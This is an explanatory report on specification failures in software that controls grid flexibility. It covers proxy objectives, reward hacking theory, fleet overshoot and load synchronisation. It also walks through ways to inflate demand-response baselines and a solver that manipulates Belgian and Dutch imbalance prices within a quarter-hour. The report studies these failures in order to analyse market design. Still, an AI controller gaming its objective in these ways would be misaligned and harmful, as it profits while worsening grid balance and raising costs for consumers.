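# Specification failures when AI agents control electricity grid flexibility

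## Grid flexibility, the software that runs it, and what a specification failure is

Grid flexibility is the ability to raise or lower electricity consumption or generation on request or in response to a price. Large power stations used to supply nearly all of it, but batteries, car chargers, heat pumps, factories and data centres now supply a growing share. Software works out when much of this equipment should draw power or feed it back, and what price to ask for doing so. The people who set up the software usually give it a simple target, either the highest profit or the lowest bill.

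That target is a proxy for a secure supply at a reasonable cost to everybody, which is harder to write down. The proxy usually works well because electricity prices tend to rise when power is scarce and fall when it is plentiful. Sometimes, though, the profitable action makes the grid's problem worse. A *specification failure* is harm that arises because a controller (here, whatever sets the equipment's output or its bids) meets its stated objective or rules while defeating their purpose.

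### Why supply and demand must match every second

The wires of a power network store practically no energy, so generators must produce what consumers draw at the moment they draw it. Any mismatch first affects the spinning turbines, which slow down when demand exceeds supply and speed up when supply exceeds demand. The frequency of the alternating current changes with their speed, so the balance can be monitored in real time by measuring the frequency at any wall socket.

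Britain's mains current alternates 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The system operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), keeps supply and demand equal in real time and the network within its limits. By law it must keep frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz, and it aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz in normal conditions, according to NESO's *What is frequency?* During a heatwave in June 2026, with low wind and reduced gas generation, frequency stayed within the legal limits, ranging from 49.66 to 50.23 Hz, as NESO's director of system operations reported (Dyke, in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*). Customers could start to lose supply at 48.8 Hz.

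Balancing the grid now requires faster responses. Heavy turbines in thermal power stations resist sudden changes of speed, so as those stations close, the system reacts more quickly to any mismatch between supply and demand. Since 2020 NESO has bought a service that responds within half a second, which has to be automated because no person can react that fast.

Flexibility can also come from ordinary equipment. pv magazine's *Field trial shows third-party control of residential heat pumps can provide grid flexibility* (2025) describes a trial in southern England in which a third party controlled air-source heat pumps in 30 buildings, with another 30 for comparison, and cut average power significantly during periods of high demand. One heat pump is far too small to matter to a control room, but a few thousand can matter when they are run by an *aggregator*, a firm that controls many small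 devices and sells their combined flexibility. The industry calls it *demand response* when customers change their electricity use in return for payment or a lower price.

### One battery through a day

Britain's electricity market has followed the same basic design since 2001. Firms trade as though the network had no limits, and each firm decides its own schedule. The system operator then adjusts those schedules where the network cannot carry the power, and corrects any remaining imbalance between supply and demand. NESO's *Reformed National Pricing Balancing, Settlement and Dispatch Call for Input* (2026) calls this arrangement self-dispatch and describes NESO's role as "residual balancer".

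A hypothetical battery in the north of the country can charge or discharge at 50 megawatts (MW) and hold 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). This example ignores the energy lost in charging.

The day before, its operator bids into an auction that sets one wholesale price for each of the next day's 48 half-hours, as Business Energy Deals' *Trading on the British wholesale electricity market* explains. The operator buys 100 MWh for delivery between 02:00 and 04:00 at £40 per MWh and sells 100 MWh for 17:00 to 19:00 at £120. If nothing else happens, the operator earns £8,000 for the day.

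Firms usually go on trading through the day in the intraday market as forecasts change. Suppose the wind now looks likely to drop later in the evening. The price for the half-hour starting at 17:00 falls to £90, and the price for the one starting at 19:00 rises to £150. The operator buys back the 25 MWh it had sold for 17:00, sells the same energy for 19:00, and gains another £1,500. The battery's *state of charge*, the amount of energy it holds at a given moment, limits how often the operator can repeat this.

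At gate closure, one hour before each half-hour begins, the operator must give NESO a final notification of what the battery will do. NESO then uses the Balancing Mechanism, a continuous auction in which units post "offers" (prices for generating more or consuming less) and "bids" (prices for generating less or consuming more). According to NESO's *What is the Balancing Mechanism?*, control room staff generally pick the cheapest units that can physically deliver, with some allowance for location. Once NESO accepts a unit's price, the unit must carry out the instruction. NESO sent about 20,000 instructions in December 2023 and over 200,000 in June 2025.

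At 18:00 the lines running south from our battery have no room left. NESO accepts the operator's bid of £70 per MWh to cancel the discharge. The operator hands NESO £70 for each of 25 MWh, keeps the £120 it earned in the auction, and still has the energy to sell again. NESO meanwhile has to pay another unit, south of the bottleneck, to generate in the battery's place. (Stored energy makes all of this awkward to plan. The older data fields in which units declared their limits did not cater for equipment that both imports and exports, NESO found, and a rule change adds new ones for storage.)

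The operator could also have sold *ancillary services*, such as frequency response and reserve, which the system operator buys to keep the grid stable. *Frequency Response Services*, published by NESO's predecessor, National Grid ESO, separates dynamic response, which follows frequency second by second, from non-dynamic response, which usually switches on at a set deviation. A 50 MW battery that holds 10 MW ready for either has only 40 MW left to trade, so its operator must guess in advance which market will pay better.

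Last comes settlement. Elexon, the company that runs the settlement system, compares the volume each firm traded with the volume its meters recorded, after adjusting for accepted bids and offers. Elexon's *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner's Guide* puts it in terms of buying and selling: a generator that falls short must buy the missing energy. The rate for the difference is the *imbalance price*, and Elexon's *Imbalance Pricing Guidance* confirms that a single calculation now sets it for firms that are over and firms that are under. In symbols:

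imbalance payment = imbalance price × (metered volume − traded volume)

Because there is a single imbalance price, operators can profit by deliberately departing from their schedules, which is called *implicit balancing* (also passive balancing, or in Britain "NIV chasing", after the net imbalance volume). For example, if the country as a whole is short and the imbalance price is £200/MWh, an operator that has sold nothing but discharges 10 MWh collects £2,000. Implicit balancing often helps balance the grid. Units outside the Balancing Mechanism can do it most freely because they file no notifications for NESO to hold them to.

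### Four kinds of controller

People could make all of these decisions, and in 2001 they generally did. Software now makes many of them. Programs differ considerably in how they choose an action, and people talking about "AI in the grid" tend to overlook these differences.

The simplest controllers follow *fixed rules*, such as discharging when the price passes £100 or switching on when frequency falls to a certain level. Non-dynamic frequency response works this way, as do the energy systems of many buildings (Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik, 2026, *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*). These controllers apply their rules exactly as written and do not search for better actions.

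*Mathematical optimisation* starts from a forecast. For the invented battery, the software solves a problem like this one:

maximise Σ p(t) × [d(t) − c(t)]

subject to s(t+1) = s(t) + c(t) − d(t), with s between 0 and 100, and c and d each between 0 and 25

Here p(t) is the forecast price in half-hour t, c(t) and d(t) are the energy charged and discharged in MWh, and s(t) is the state of charge. A solver finds the schedule with the highest forecast profit, and the operator runs it again whenever the forecast changes. EPRI, an American research institute, describes forecasting prices and controlling storage accordingly as the traditional approach. The problem includes the battery's limits because somebody wrote them in, but nobody wrote in the full line to the south, so the solver can't account for it.

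The forecast may come from machine learning even when the controller does not. In October 2023, the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec put neural networks into production to forecast demand, Verdict reported. How the utility uses those forecasts is a separate matter.

In *reinforcement learning*, the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in a given situation) to collect more reward, without making an explicit plan. Ju and Crozier's *Learning a Local Trading Strategy* applied it to large batteries sited with solar farms and reached on average 61 percent, and at best 96 percent, of an approximate optimum that assumes knowledge of the future. Miskiw, Ludwig and Semmelmann studied battery bidding across the day-ahead and intraday markets using optimisation, reinforcement learning, and a "rolling" algorithm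 that keeps revising its trades as intraday prices move. They still found it challenging to place day-ahead bids that anticipate the next day's intraday profits.

Learned controllers have run real equipment, mostly heating. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a reinforcement learning controller and a model predictive controller each ran the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. Moshari and colleagues' system ran for a long period in several buildings on a district heating network. But Lee, Braun and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests of both methods in buildings, concluded that adoption was limited, and judged the test protocols unreliable in 71 percent of the papers.

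There is even less public evidence about market bidding. The trading company enspired advertises "self-learning trading strategies" in intraday markets to support its human traders, but does not name the method, which could be reinforcement learning or a model that somebody refits each week.

The newest kind is the *language-model agent*, in which a large language model reads a request, plans the steps and calls other programs to carry them out. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) traces a shift in power-systems research from stand-alone forecasting and control models to such agents. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) argue that a trusted solver should produce the numbers, never the language model, and that a separate check should test the result against physical limits before an operator sees it. In their car-charging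 test, the agent matched the solver's optimum and cut the energy that cars failed to receive by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 compared with a language model working alone. In a harder test, on simulated networks that had lost a component, it repaired 17 of 39 cases.

This design deals with wrong arithmetic and impossible schedules but does little about a wrong objective, because an agent that reproduces the solver's optimum also repeats any omissions in the objective.

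Commercial use of language-model agents has begun, but reports are vague about what the agents do. The consultancy BCG (2026) says that expanding power trading firms have started to deploy agentic AI. Elsewhere, BCG describes agents that retrieve information, check rules, prepare actions and route approvals to people. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026), the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper plans to let agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously while human operators remain accountable and manage risk. The utility declined to say which processes. Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative reports that utilities more broadly are still exploring AI for grid operations, and that adoption will depend on validation and regulators' confidence. An expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) doubts that most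 utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry in September 2026, partly because it could not tell how extensively the state's utilities already used AI.

Fixed rules and optimisation on forecasts are the established methods. Learned forecasts are in production, but learned control of market bids is hard to confirm from outside. The word *auto-bidder* refers to software that sets or submits market bids with little or no human intervention, whether or not it uses learned control. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) finds that such software makes most rebids by batteries. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026) defines auto-bidding as bidding by a computer algorithm with "a pre-defined set of instructions or rules", which could include a spreadsheet macro.

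Human approval varies just as much. Some Australian set-ups may give no one a chance to check a bid before it reaches the market, which the AER treats as higher risk. Emerald AI, whose software adjusts the power use of data centres, told Utility Dive that utilities "retain full dispatch authority" and that both sides agree limits in advance. By contrast, the founder of the Chinese energy company Envision speaks of factories becoming "autonomous energy managers" in the World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026). That is a supplier's description of its own product, and it leaves unclear whether anyone approves the schedules.

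### Proxy objectives and the three gaps

Every kind of controller needs a measurable target, so it is told to optimise a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its designers want or what the grid needs. For a battery, the usual proxy is trading profit, which is a reasonable choice. Self-dispatch rests on the idea that good prices will lead firms to do most of the balancing themselves. In the worked example, prices led the battery to charge at night and plan to discharge at the evening peak.

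In AI research, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot earned the reward by flipping the red block over. Specification failure is a slightly wider term because it also covers a fixed rule that does no optimisation but causes harm in a situation its author never considered.

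In electricity the failures come from three gaps between the proxy and the purpose, which often overlap.

In the **pricing gap**, the price omits a cost. Britain has one national wholesale price, so a battery behind a full line in Scotland faces the same price as one in London. NESO acknowledges that this can give flexible equipment the wrong signal. The imbalance price does not correct it, because NESO removes the cost of actions taken for network reasons before calculating that price. FTI Consulting found that, for four northern batteries between April and September 2024, 59 percent of the volume NESO instructed in the Balancing Mechanism went to cancelling the batteries' own schedules. Some units behind export bottlenecks also announced further output after NESO had turned them down. NESO put the cost of this to consumers at £136.3 million for the year to October 2025, and traced 81.7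 percent of the balancing part of that cost to storage. NESO does not separate schedules set by software from those set by traders in either figure, but this hardly matters for the pricing gap, since both face the same price.

**The measurement gap** arises when payment rests on a poor measurement. British settlement counts energy per half-hour. A battery that discharges at 50 MW for fifteen minutes and then stops delivers 12.5 MWh, the same as one that discharges at 25 MW for the full thirty minutes. Settlement treats the two alike, but the control room has to cope with a sudden 50 MW step from the first. Demand response has a worse version of this problem, because nobody can meter electricity that a customer did not use. Payment therefore depends on a *baseline*, an estimate of what the customer would have used. A factory with a baseline of 10 MWh and actual use of 8 MWh earns payment for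 2 MWh. If it can push the baseline up to 12 MWh, it earns payment for 4 MWh and the grid gets no extra relief.

**In a coordination gap, the objective ignores what other controllers will do.** The optimisation problem above assumes that the battery's own actions do not affect the price p(t). For one battery, that is nearly true. But suppose the country is short by 100 MW, the imbalance price jumps, and forty operators each find it profitable to discharge 50 MW. Together they add 2,000 MW and turn the shortage into a surplus of 1,900 MW. This is *overshoot*, a combined response larger than the shortage or surplus it was meant to correct.

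NESO believes it saw something like this on 8 November 2025. From 20:30 until 21:00, demand repeatedly rose and fell and frequency swung with it, each major swing lasting about a minute. NESO attributes the movements to implicit balancing by units outside the Balancing Mechanism, up to roughly 2,000 MW at one point, and its own instructions to batteries may have set off further rounds. The imbalance over the whole half-hour came to just 13.4 MW, so the episode barely appears in the settlement figures, which is an example of the measurement gap. NESO inferred this explanation. It cannot see about 33,000 MW of small-scale equipment, more than three quarters of the total, in real time, and its account does not establish whether rules, optimisers, learned policies or people caused the swings.

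Using more learned controllers would not necessarily widen this last gap. Ju and Crozier found that behavior varied more between sites under their learned controllers than under simple rules. This variation should reduce the ramps that occur when many batteries do the same thing at once.

### Fraud, attacks, faults and human gaming

Many harms on a power grid are not specification failures. A firm that falsifies its meter readings may be exploiting a sound payment rule. In a cyberattack, an outsider replaces the controller's instructions or inputs, so the result is not evidence about the objective the owner wrote. In a hardware fault, the equipment fails to do what the controller commanded. As a rough test, the specification is at fault if the harm would have occurred even with truthful reporting, no outside interference and every device working as designed.

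The awkward cases involve people who knew what they were doing. A trader who knowingly exploits a rule that pays for nothing may well be breaking the law. Regulators have several offences available. Australia's electricity rules, for example, prohibit false or misleading bids, and its competition law prohibits cartels. These offences concern the firm's conduct, but the payment rule is flawed regardless, and a program that took the same truthful actions without detecting the flaw would earn the same money. Cases of human gaming are therefore useful evidence about software, even when no software took part.

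Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a specification is slightly off, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. As optimisers improve, an ordinary one may therefore find loopholes that once took a clever trader to spot.

Software can exploit a loophole only if it can take the actions involved and its objective covers a long enough period to count the reward. In the example of the factory with the inflated baseline, a controller that plans one day at a time, with the baseline entered as a constant, will never find a way to inflate it. A controller that trains on a simulated year, in which the baseline is recalculated from the factory's past consumption, could find one even if nobody intended it to.

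## Theory: when following a price or payment works against the grid

Simple arithmetic can often show that the profitable action differs from the useful one before anyone runs software. It can also show how large the fleet or payment must be for the difference to matter.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that optimisation can turn against its purpose. A proxy is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Writing J for the total reward that a policy π can expect, the controller must have two policies available, π and π′, such that

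J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Their example is a robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it scores more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would rather have the other two clean. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy still leaves out the kitchen, but the robot never scores more for a result the owner likes less. Leaving something out of an objective is therefore not always dangerous.

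The hypothetical 100 MWh battery in the north of Britain now has only the price spread as its objective, meaning its revenue from selling energy minus the cost of buying it. The battery charged overnight at £40 per MWh. It can sell at 17:00, when the price is £120 and the line to the south is full, or at 21:00, when the price is £100 and the line has room. For simplicity, each price equals the cost of the generation the battery could replace.

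| Policy | Profit (proxy) | Saving in generation cost (true objective) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at 17:00, line full | £8,000 | −£4,000 |
| Sell at 21:00, line clear | £6,000 | £6,000 |

If the battery sells at 21:00, it replaces £10,000 of generation with energy that cost £4,000. If it sells at 17:00, its energy cannot leave the north, so the system operator turns down a wind farm there by the same amount. That saves no fuel, and the £4,000 spent on charging is wasted. Moving the sale from 21:00 to 17:00 raises the proxy but lowers the true objective, so the price spread is hackable.

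Skalse and colleagues prove that if the controller may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is safe from such reversals only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives gives every policy the same score.

The simplest version of the proof uses random choices between policies. Suppose the two objectives agree on which policy is best and which is worst. A controller can run the best policy with some probability and the worst otherwise, and as that probability rises, both scores rise steadily from their lowest values to their highest. Any other policy therefore has the same proxy score as one of these mixtures and the same true score as one that may be different. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one objective and lower on the other, which is a reversal. If there are no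 reversals, the two mixtures must be the same for every policy, so the objectives rank all policies alike.

The result changes when the list of policies is finite, as it would be for a battery that can only charge at full power, discharge at full power or rest. Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for such a list (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected a technical condition in the theorem). The designer still has to find such a proxy, and the table shows that the price spread is hackable.

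This definition of "hackable" is strict, because one bad pair among millions of schedules is enough to make a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to what a system operator would care about. It starts from a base policy, such as the way human traders used to run the battery. The proxy must correlate with the true objective under that policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy did. The price spread can pass this test even if the optimised battery works against the grid on a few evenings when its line is full, provided that it does enough good on other days.

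### How a delayed response overshoots

The battery went wrong because its price left out the full line. Overshoot can happen even when the price leaves nothing out.

Suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid short by d megawatts. Controllers respond one step later, and together they supply k megawatts for every megawatt of shortage they saw. A step might be a five-minute price interval, or the minute it takes for a published figure to reach the batteries. If s(t) is the shortage at step t, then

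s(t+1) = d − k × s(t)

With d = 100 MW and k = 0.5, the shortage goes 100, 50, 75, 62.5 and settles near 66.7 MW. With k = 1.5, it goes 100, −50, 175, −162.5 (negative numbers are surpluses), and the swings keep growing.

The shortage would stay constant if it reached d/(1+k), which is 66.7 MW for the weaker response and 40 MW for the stronger. At each step, its distance from that level is multiplied by −k, so the shortage alternates above and below it. The swings shrink if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1. At exactly k = 1, the shortage alternates between 100 and 0 MW indefinitely. The stronger response would leave the grid better off if the shortage could settle at 40 MW.

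Each controller adds its own share to k. For example, a battery that supplies 5 MW for every 100 MW of shortage adds 0.05. With ten identical batteries, k = 0.5 and the grid settles. With thirty, k = 1.5 and it does not, even though an engineer who tested any one of them alone would find it stable.

British market data show a similar contrast between a single battery and the fleet, though in prices rather than stability. The fleet now routinely shapes balancing prices, but *Decarbonising price formation* (2026) finds that no individual battery sets them often enough to control them. In 2025, the top five of 137 battery units accounted for only 13.8 percent of the price-setting done by batteries.

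### Real-time prices as a feedback loop

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, worked out a fuller version in which controllers respond to a price. Producers and consumers in their model take each price as given and maximise their own benefit. The system operator knows what generation costs but not how much consumers value electricity. Before each interval it therefore forecasts demand, in the simplest case by assuming that demand will stay where it was, and sets the price at the cost of the last unit needed to meet the forecast. Consumers see the price and adjust:

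supply at price p(t+1) = demand at price p(t)

A high price cuts consumption, so the operator forecasts low demand and sets a low price, and consumers then switch everything back on.

Whether this dies out depends on *elasticity*, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. If demand is half as elastic as supply, a price that starts 10 percent too high is next about 5 percent too low, then 2.5 percent too high. If demand is one and a half times as elastic, the errors grow from 10 to 15 to 22.5 percent. The ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity has the same role as k. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if the largest value of this ratio over all prices is below 1.

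They prove only that a ratio below 1 is enough for stability. They also warn that the system eventually becomes unstable once the ratio exceeds 1, but one of their examples is stable with a ratio of 2 because part of its demand does not respond to the price. They prove that example's stability with a modified measure of elasticity.

Prices and output can become erratic well before that point. The average proportional change in supply from one interval to the next can be as high as C/(1 − ratio), where C depends on the size of the outside disturbances. This ceiling is 2C at a ratio of 0.5 and 10C at 0.9, though the actual change in a particular market may be much smaller. In a simulated day of five-minute prices, with nearly all demand responding, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another simulation, with different costs and about 70 percent of demand not responding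 to the price, it was 2.3 times as high. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that a small share of customers on real-time prices would not severely destabilise the grid.

The model leaves out transmission constraints, line losses and generator capacity limits, and assumes that reserves never run out and cost the same as ordinary generation. Demand in each interval depends only on the current price, so customers who put off using electricity do not make up for it later. With no transmission constraints, the price accurately reflects the cost of meeting the demand that the operator forecast. The swings come from timing, so a separate price for each location would not prevent them.

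Roozbehani and colleagues tested whether better forecasts, built from weighted averages of past demand, would stabilise the market. In simulation, the forecasts could not do so from every starting point once the ratio passed 1.05, but they could keep the market stable near its balance point up to a ratio of about 3.

### What holds the swings back

No real fleet can follow the k = 1.5 sequence for long, because batteries have a maximum power. After the forty batteries in the earlier example overshoot, they can at most all charge at full power, which turns the surplus into a shortage of 2,100 MW. The swings then continue at the same size. Limited storage would end a long discharge in one direction, but it does little to end these swings, because each battery recharges in one step most of the energy it discharged in the step before. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (2026),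 simulated firms in Belgium produced similar overshoot and oscillations when they ignored their own effect on the market.

Making the fleet respond gradually helps more. If the k = 1.5 fleet moves only halfway from its present output to its target at each step, the shortage goes from 100 MW to 25, 43.75 and 39.1, and settles at 40 MW, with the same batteries and the same eventual response. *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior* (2026) applies a related idea to price-setting, correcting prices step by step from live measurements of the network. The method converges even when the price-setter misjudges how sensitive customers are to price.

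Reserves also damp the swings. Electricity prices typically stay fixed for 5 to 15 minutes (*Online Electricity Pricing from Frequency Measurements*, 2026), while fast automatic control corrects frequency deviations. If reserves remove half of every shortage before the other controllers respond, a k of 1.5 acts like 0.75 and the grid settles. This fails once the reserves run out, or if the controllers follow a price that still reflects the full shortage.

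The simple model also assumes that no controller anticipates the others. Forty operators who understood the situation could each discharge 2.5 MW to meet the 100 MW shortage exactly. But they would need a good idea of what the others intended, because if each expected the other thirty-nine to act, nobody would. System operators have a similar problem. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) notes that publishing an estimated imbalance price may cause a response large enough to change the final price, so it includes simulated batteries in the forecast.

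An auction can do some of this coordination in advance. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) distinguishes open-loop prices, which stay as posted whatever load they trigger, from closed-loop prices, which adjust to that load. Retailers that expect their customers' cars to charge in the cheapest hours can submit bids that depend on the price. The extra demand then raises the price of those hours before anyone plugs in, and some of the charging moves to other hours. The paper cites an earlier simulation of 900 German households in which price-responsive charging increased the peak under open-loop prices but not under closed-loop ones. Price feedback is therefore stabilising when it arrives before people commit, but can be destabilising afterwards.

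### Losing the benefit of randomness

Many small devices are easy for a grid to serve because they switch on and off at different times. A million water heaters might each draw 1 kW when running and run a quarter of the time. If they switch independently, their combined load averages 250 MW and typically differs from that by only about 0.4 MW, because the random differences nearly cancel. Engineers call this *load diversity*.

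A common signal makes the heaters switch at the same time. Even though each heater is operating normally, the load jumps to 1,000 MW if they all switch on when the price falls at midnight, and drops to zero if they all switch off.

A signal can keep affecting the load after it ends. Suppose an aggregator turns all the water heaters off for an hour to relieve the evening peak. The tanks cool, and when the hour ends, a large share of the thermostats switch their heaters on at the same time. Those heaters then tend to finish at about the same time, so the load rises and falls in waves until differences between the tanks spread out the heating cycles again.

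Differences among devices may not be enough to prevent large swings in demand. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017) simulated a varied group of thermostatic devices that bid for power in a market with a new price every five minutes. When the underlying price fell sharply, many devices competed to run at once, and their demand went on oscillating widely. Earlier research had found that variety among devices damps such oscillations when an operator switches the devices directly.

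Devices can also synchronise without a price, by responding to the grid's frequency. Kasis and Lestas (2020), in *Frequency Regulation with Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, describe the usual remedy of making each device wait a random time before responding. This restores diversity but slows the response in an emergency. They instead propose fixed frequency thresholds for switching, and derive conditions under which the devices avoid synchronising. *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2013) supports another method with a proof for identical devices and simulations for mixed ones. Designers can therefore correct the loss of diversity if they know that their devices share a signal.

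### The arithmetic of inflating a baseline

Demand response payments create a different incentive, which a single customer can exploit. The programme pays customers for using less than a baseline during events, which are periods when it asks them to cut back. Suppose the baseline is the customer's average use over the last ten days without an event. Using 1 kWh more on each of those days, at £0.25 per kWh, costs £2.50 and raises the baseline by 1 kWh. At the next event, the measured reduction is 1 kWh larger, which earns an extra £3 if the payment is £3 per kWh. The customer gains £0.50 and the grid gets no benefit.

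In general, if N days count towards the baseline, extra electricity costs c per kWh, the event payment is r per kWh and M events use the same baseline days, inflation pays when

M × r > N × c

Small changes in the terms can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Cost | Extra payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £2.50 | £3.00 | £0.50 |
| Event payment of £2 | £2.50 | £2.00 | −£0.50 |
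| Electricity at £0.35 | £3.50 | £3.00 | −£0.50 |
| Five baseline days | £1.25 | £3.00 | £1.75 |
| Two events in a row | £2.50 | £6.00 | £3.50 |
| Battery that loses 10 percent | £0.25 | £3.00 | £2.75 |

Repeated events matter because event days do not count towards the baseline, so the same ten inflated days can set it for two events. The battery matters even more because it charges during the hours used to calculate the baseline and gives most of the energy back later, so its owner pays only for the losses.

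Customers rarely know when an event will come. *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules* (Ellman and Xiao, 2021) shows how much they can still gain by using more electricity on ordinary days. If the baseline is a simple average of the last N ordinary days, one extra kWh on such a day is worth the expected number of future events whose baseline includes that day, times the payment per kWh, divided by N. If every day has the same chance q of an event and the season is long, the expected number is N × q/(1 − q), so N cancels out. With a 2 percent chance and a payment of £3 per kWh, the extra kWh is worth about 6 pence. Buying it for 25 pence would lose money, but a battery that shifts it for 2.5 pence makes money even if nobody knows when the event will be.

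Ellman and Xiao found this pattern when they modelled a customer in a New York programme that pays $3 per kWh and expects three events a summer. Without a useful forecast, the customer inflated the baseline with a battery. When a forecast identified two days on which an event was likely, the customer also switched on extra appliances beforehand. Each kWh of genuine reduction cost the utility 50 percent more without the forecast, and 70 percent more with it, than if the customer had been unable to inflate the baseline.

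Lengthening the baseline period does not reliably reduce baseline inflation. In simulations, Wang and Tang (2020), *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, found almost the same inflation whether the baseline averaged three days or seven. In Ellman and Xiao's study, where events followed the weather and were partly predictable, shorter baselines generally led to more inflation, but not consistently.

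The choice of days has a clearer effect. Wang and Tang report that New York's system operator averaged the highest five of the last ten weekdays, while California's averaged all ten. Under the New York rule, a customer whose use is otherwise steady needs to inflate it on only five days, which halves the cost in the example to £1.25. Consistent with this, Ellman and Xiao found more inflation when only the highest half of the days counted.

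According to *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017), California's rule scaled the baseline up or down by as much as 20 percent based on the customer's use in the couple of hours before the event. A customer could therefore inflate a true baseline of 10 kWh to 12 kWh by using 20 percent more just beforehand. If that took an extra 2 kWh, the electricity would cost £0.50 at the prices above, and the higher baseline would earn the customer an extra £6.

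Wang and Tang prove that a customer who maximises personal benefit will use no more than normal on event days and no less than normal on other days. The proof assumes that customers know how likely events are, and real customers may not bother to respond to the incentive. Some evidently do, and Ellman and Xiao point to legal settlements as evidence. Chen and Zhu, in *Incentivizing Demand Response Using Auctions*, find that estimates that ignore strategic behaviour by Taiwanese steel producers can overstate their reductions by at least 50 percent.

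A lower event payment weakens the incentive to inflate the baseline. In Wang and Tang's simulation, inflation almost disappeared when the payment was half the retail price of electricity and all seven baseline days counted. However, a lower payment also gives customers less reason to reduce consumption when the grid needs it.

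## Experiments on single controllers given a flawed objective

The calculations so far show that a profitable action can work against the grid. Experiments can test whether software finds such actions when its only instruction is to raise a number.

### Moving the price within a quarter-hour

Belgium and the Netherlands settle imbalances every 15 minutes, although their system operators correct the balance every few seconds. In *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025) tested whether a battery could profit from this difference in timing. They gave a solver a hypothetical battery of 10 MW and 20 MWh and data from real quarter-hours in 2023. They fixed how much energy the battery would draw or supply over each quarter-hour, so the solver could raise the profit only by choosing in which minutes to draw or supply it. For comparison,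 they spread the same energy evenly across the quarter-hour.

A system operator must accept worse bids as it removes more surplus power. Some firms demand payment to take the power, which makes the imbalance price negative, so a battery earns money by charging at that price.

On the evening of 25 March 2023, Belgium had a surplus of 2.66 MW over one quarter-hour. A battery charging steadily at 2.6 MW would have absorbed nearly all of it. Instead, the solver discharged the battery at full power in the seventh minute, just when the operator was removing the most surplus, and made up for this by charging at an average of 3.5 MW in the other fourteen minutes. The discharge forced the operator to accept more extreme bids, so the price for the whole quarter-hour fell from −€84.75 to −€351.26 per MWh, and the battery earned more on all the energy it drew.

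Karimi Madahi and colleagues give the extra profit as €692.90, but they appear to have counted the battery's 2.6 MW as 2.6 MWh. Charging at 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour takes only 0.65 MWh, which makes the extra profit about €173. Their figures for the other quarter-hours do not have this problem.

In another Belgian example, the surplus was 4.37 MW and the battery had to draw 8.9 MW on average. Steady charging would have turned the surplus into a shortage and lost €304.60, which is how the rule should penalize overshoot. Instead, the solver had the battery discharge in the first minute, which triggered a slower reserve that runs until the end of the quarter-hour. With that reserve active, the battery could charge at high power without reversing the imbalance. It drew the same energy as it would have by charging steadily, about twice the original surplus, and earned €195.30.

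Belgium bases its price on the volume-weighted average cost of the reserve used, whereas the Netherlands uses the most extreme price. If the same volume of reserve is used each minute, and it costs €100 in fourteen minutes and €1,000 in one, the Belgian method gives €160 and the Dutch method gives €1,000. Manipulating a single minute therefore affects the price more in the Netherlands.

The Dutch rule also has a safeguard that makes deviating rarely profitable. If the operator has used reserve in both directions with no steady trend, firms that are short pay a high price and firms with a surplus receive a low one. The solver kept the safeguard from applying by leaving the battery idle in minutes when the imbalance was close to zero. It also discharged in the sixth minute to push the price down.

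| Quarter-hour | Price with steady charging (per MWh) | Price with the solver's schedule (per MWh) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 25 March | −€84.75 | −€351.26 | about €173 |
| Belgium, 2 May | €136.90 | −€87.80 | €499.90 |
| Netherlands, 26 January | €133.50 | −€255.00 | €550.39 |

The worst case for the grid came just after midnight on 17 January. The Dutch operator used reserve in both directions, but with a steady upward trend, so the rule treated the whole quarter-hour as a shortage. The battery discharged at an average of 9 MW, which made the imbalance worse for most of that time. In the fourteenth minute it charged, which raised the price it would receive for the rest of the quarter-hour.

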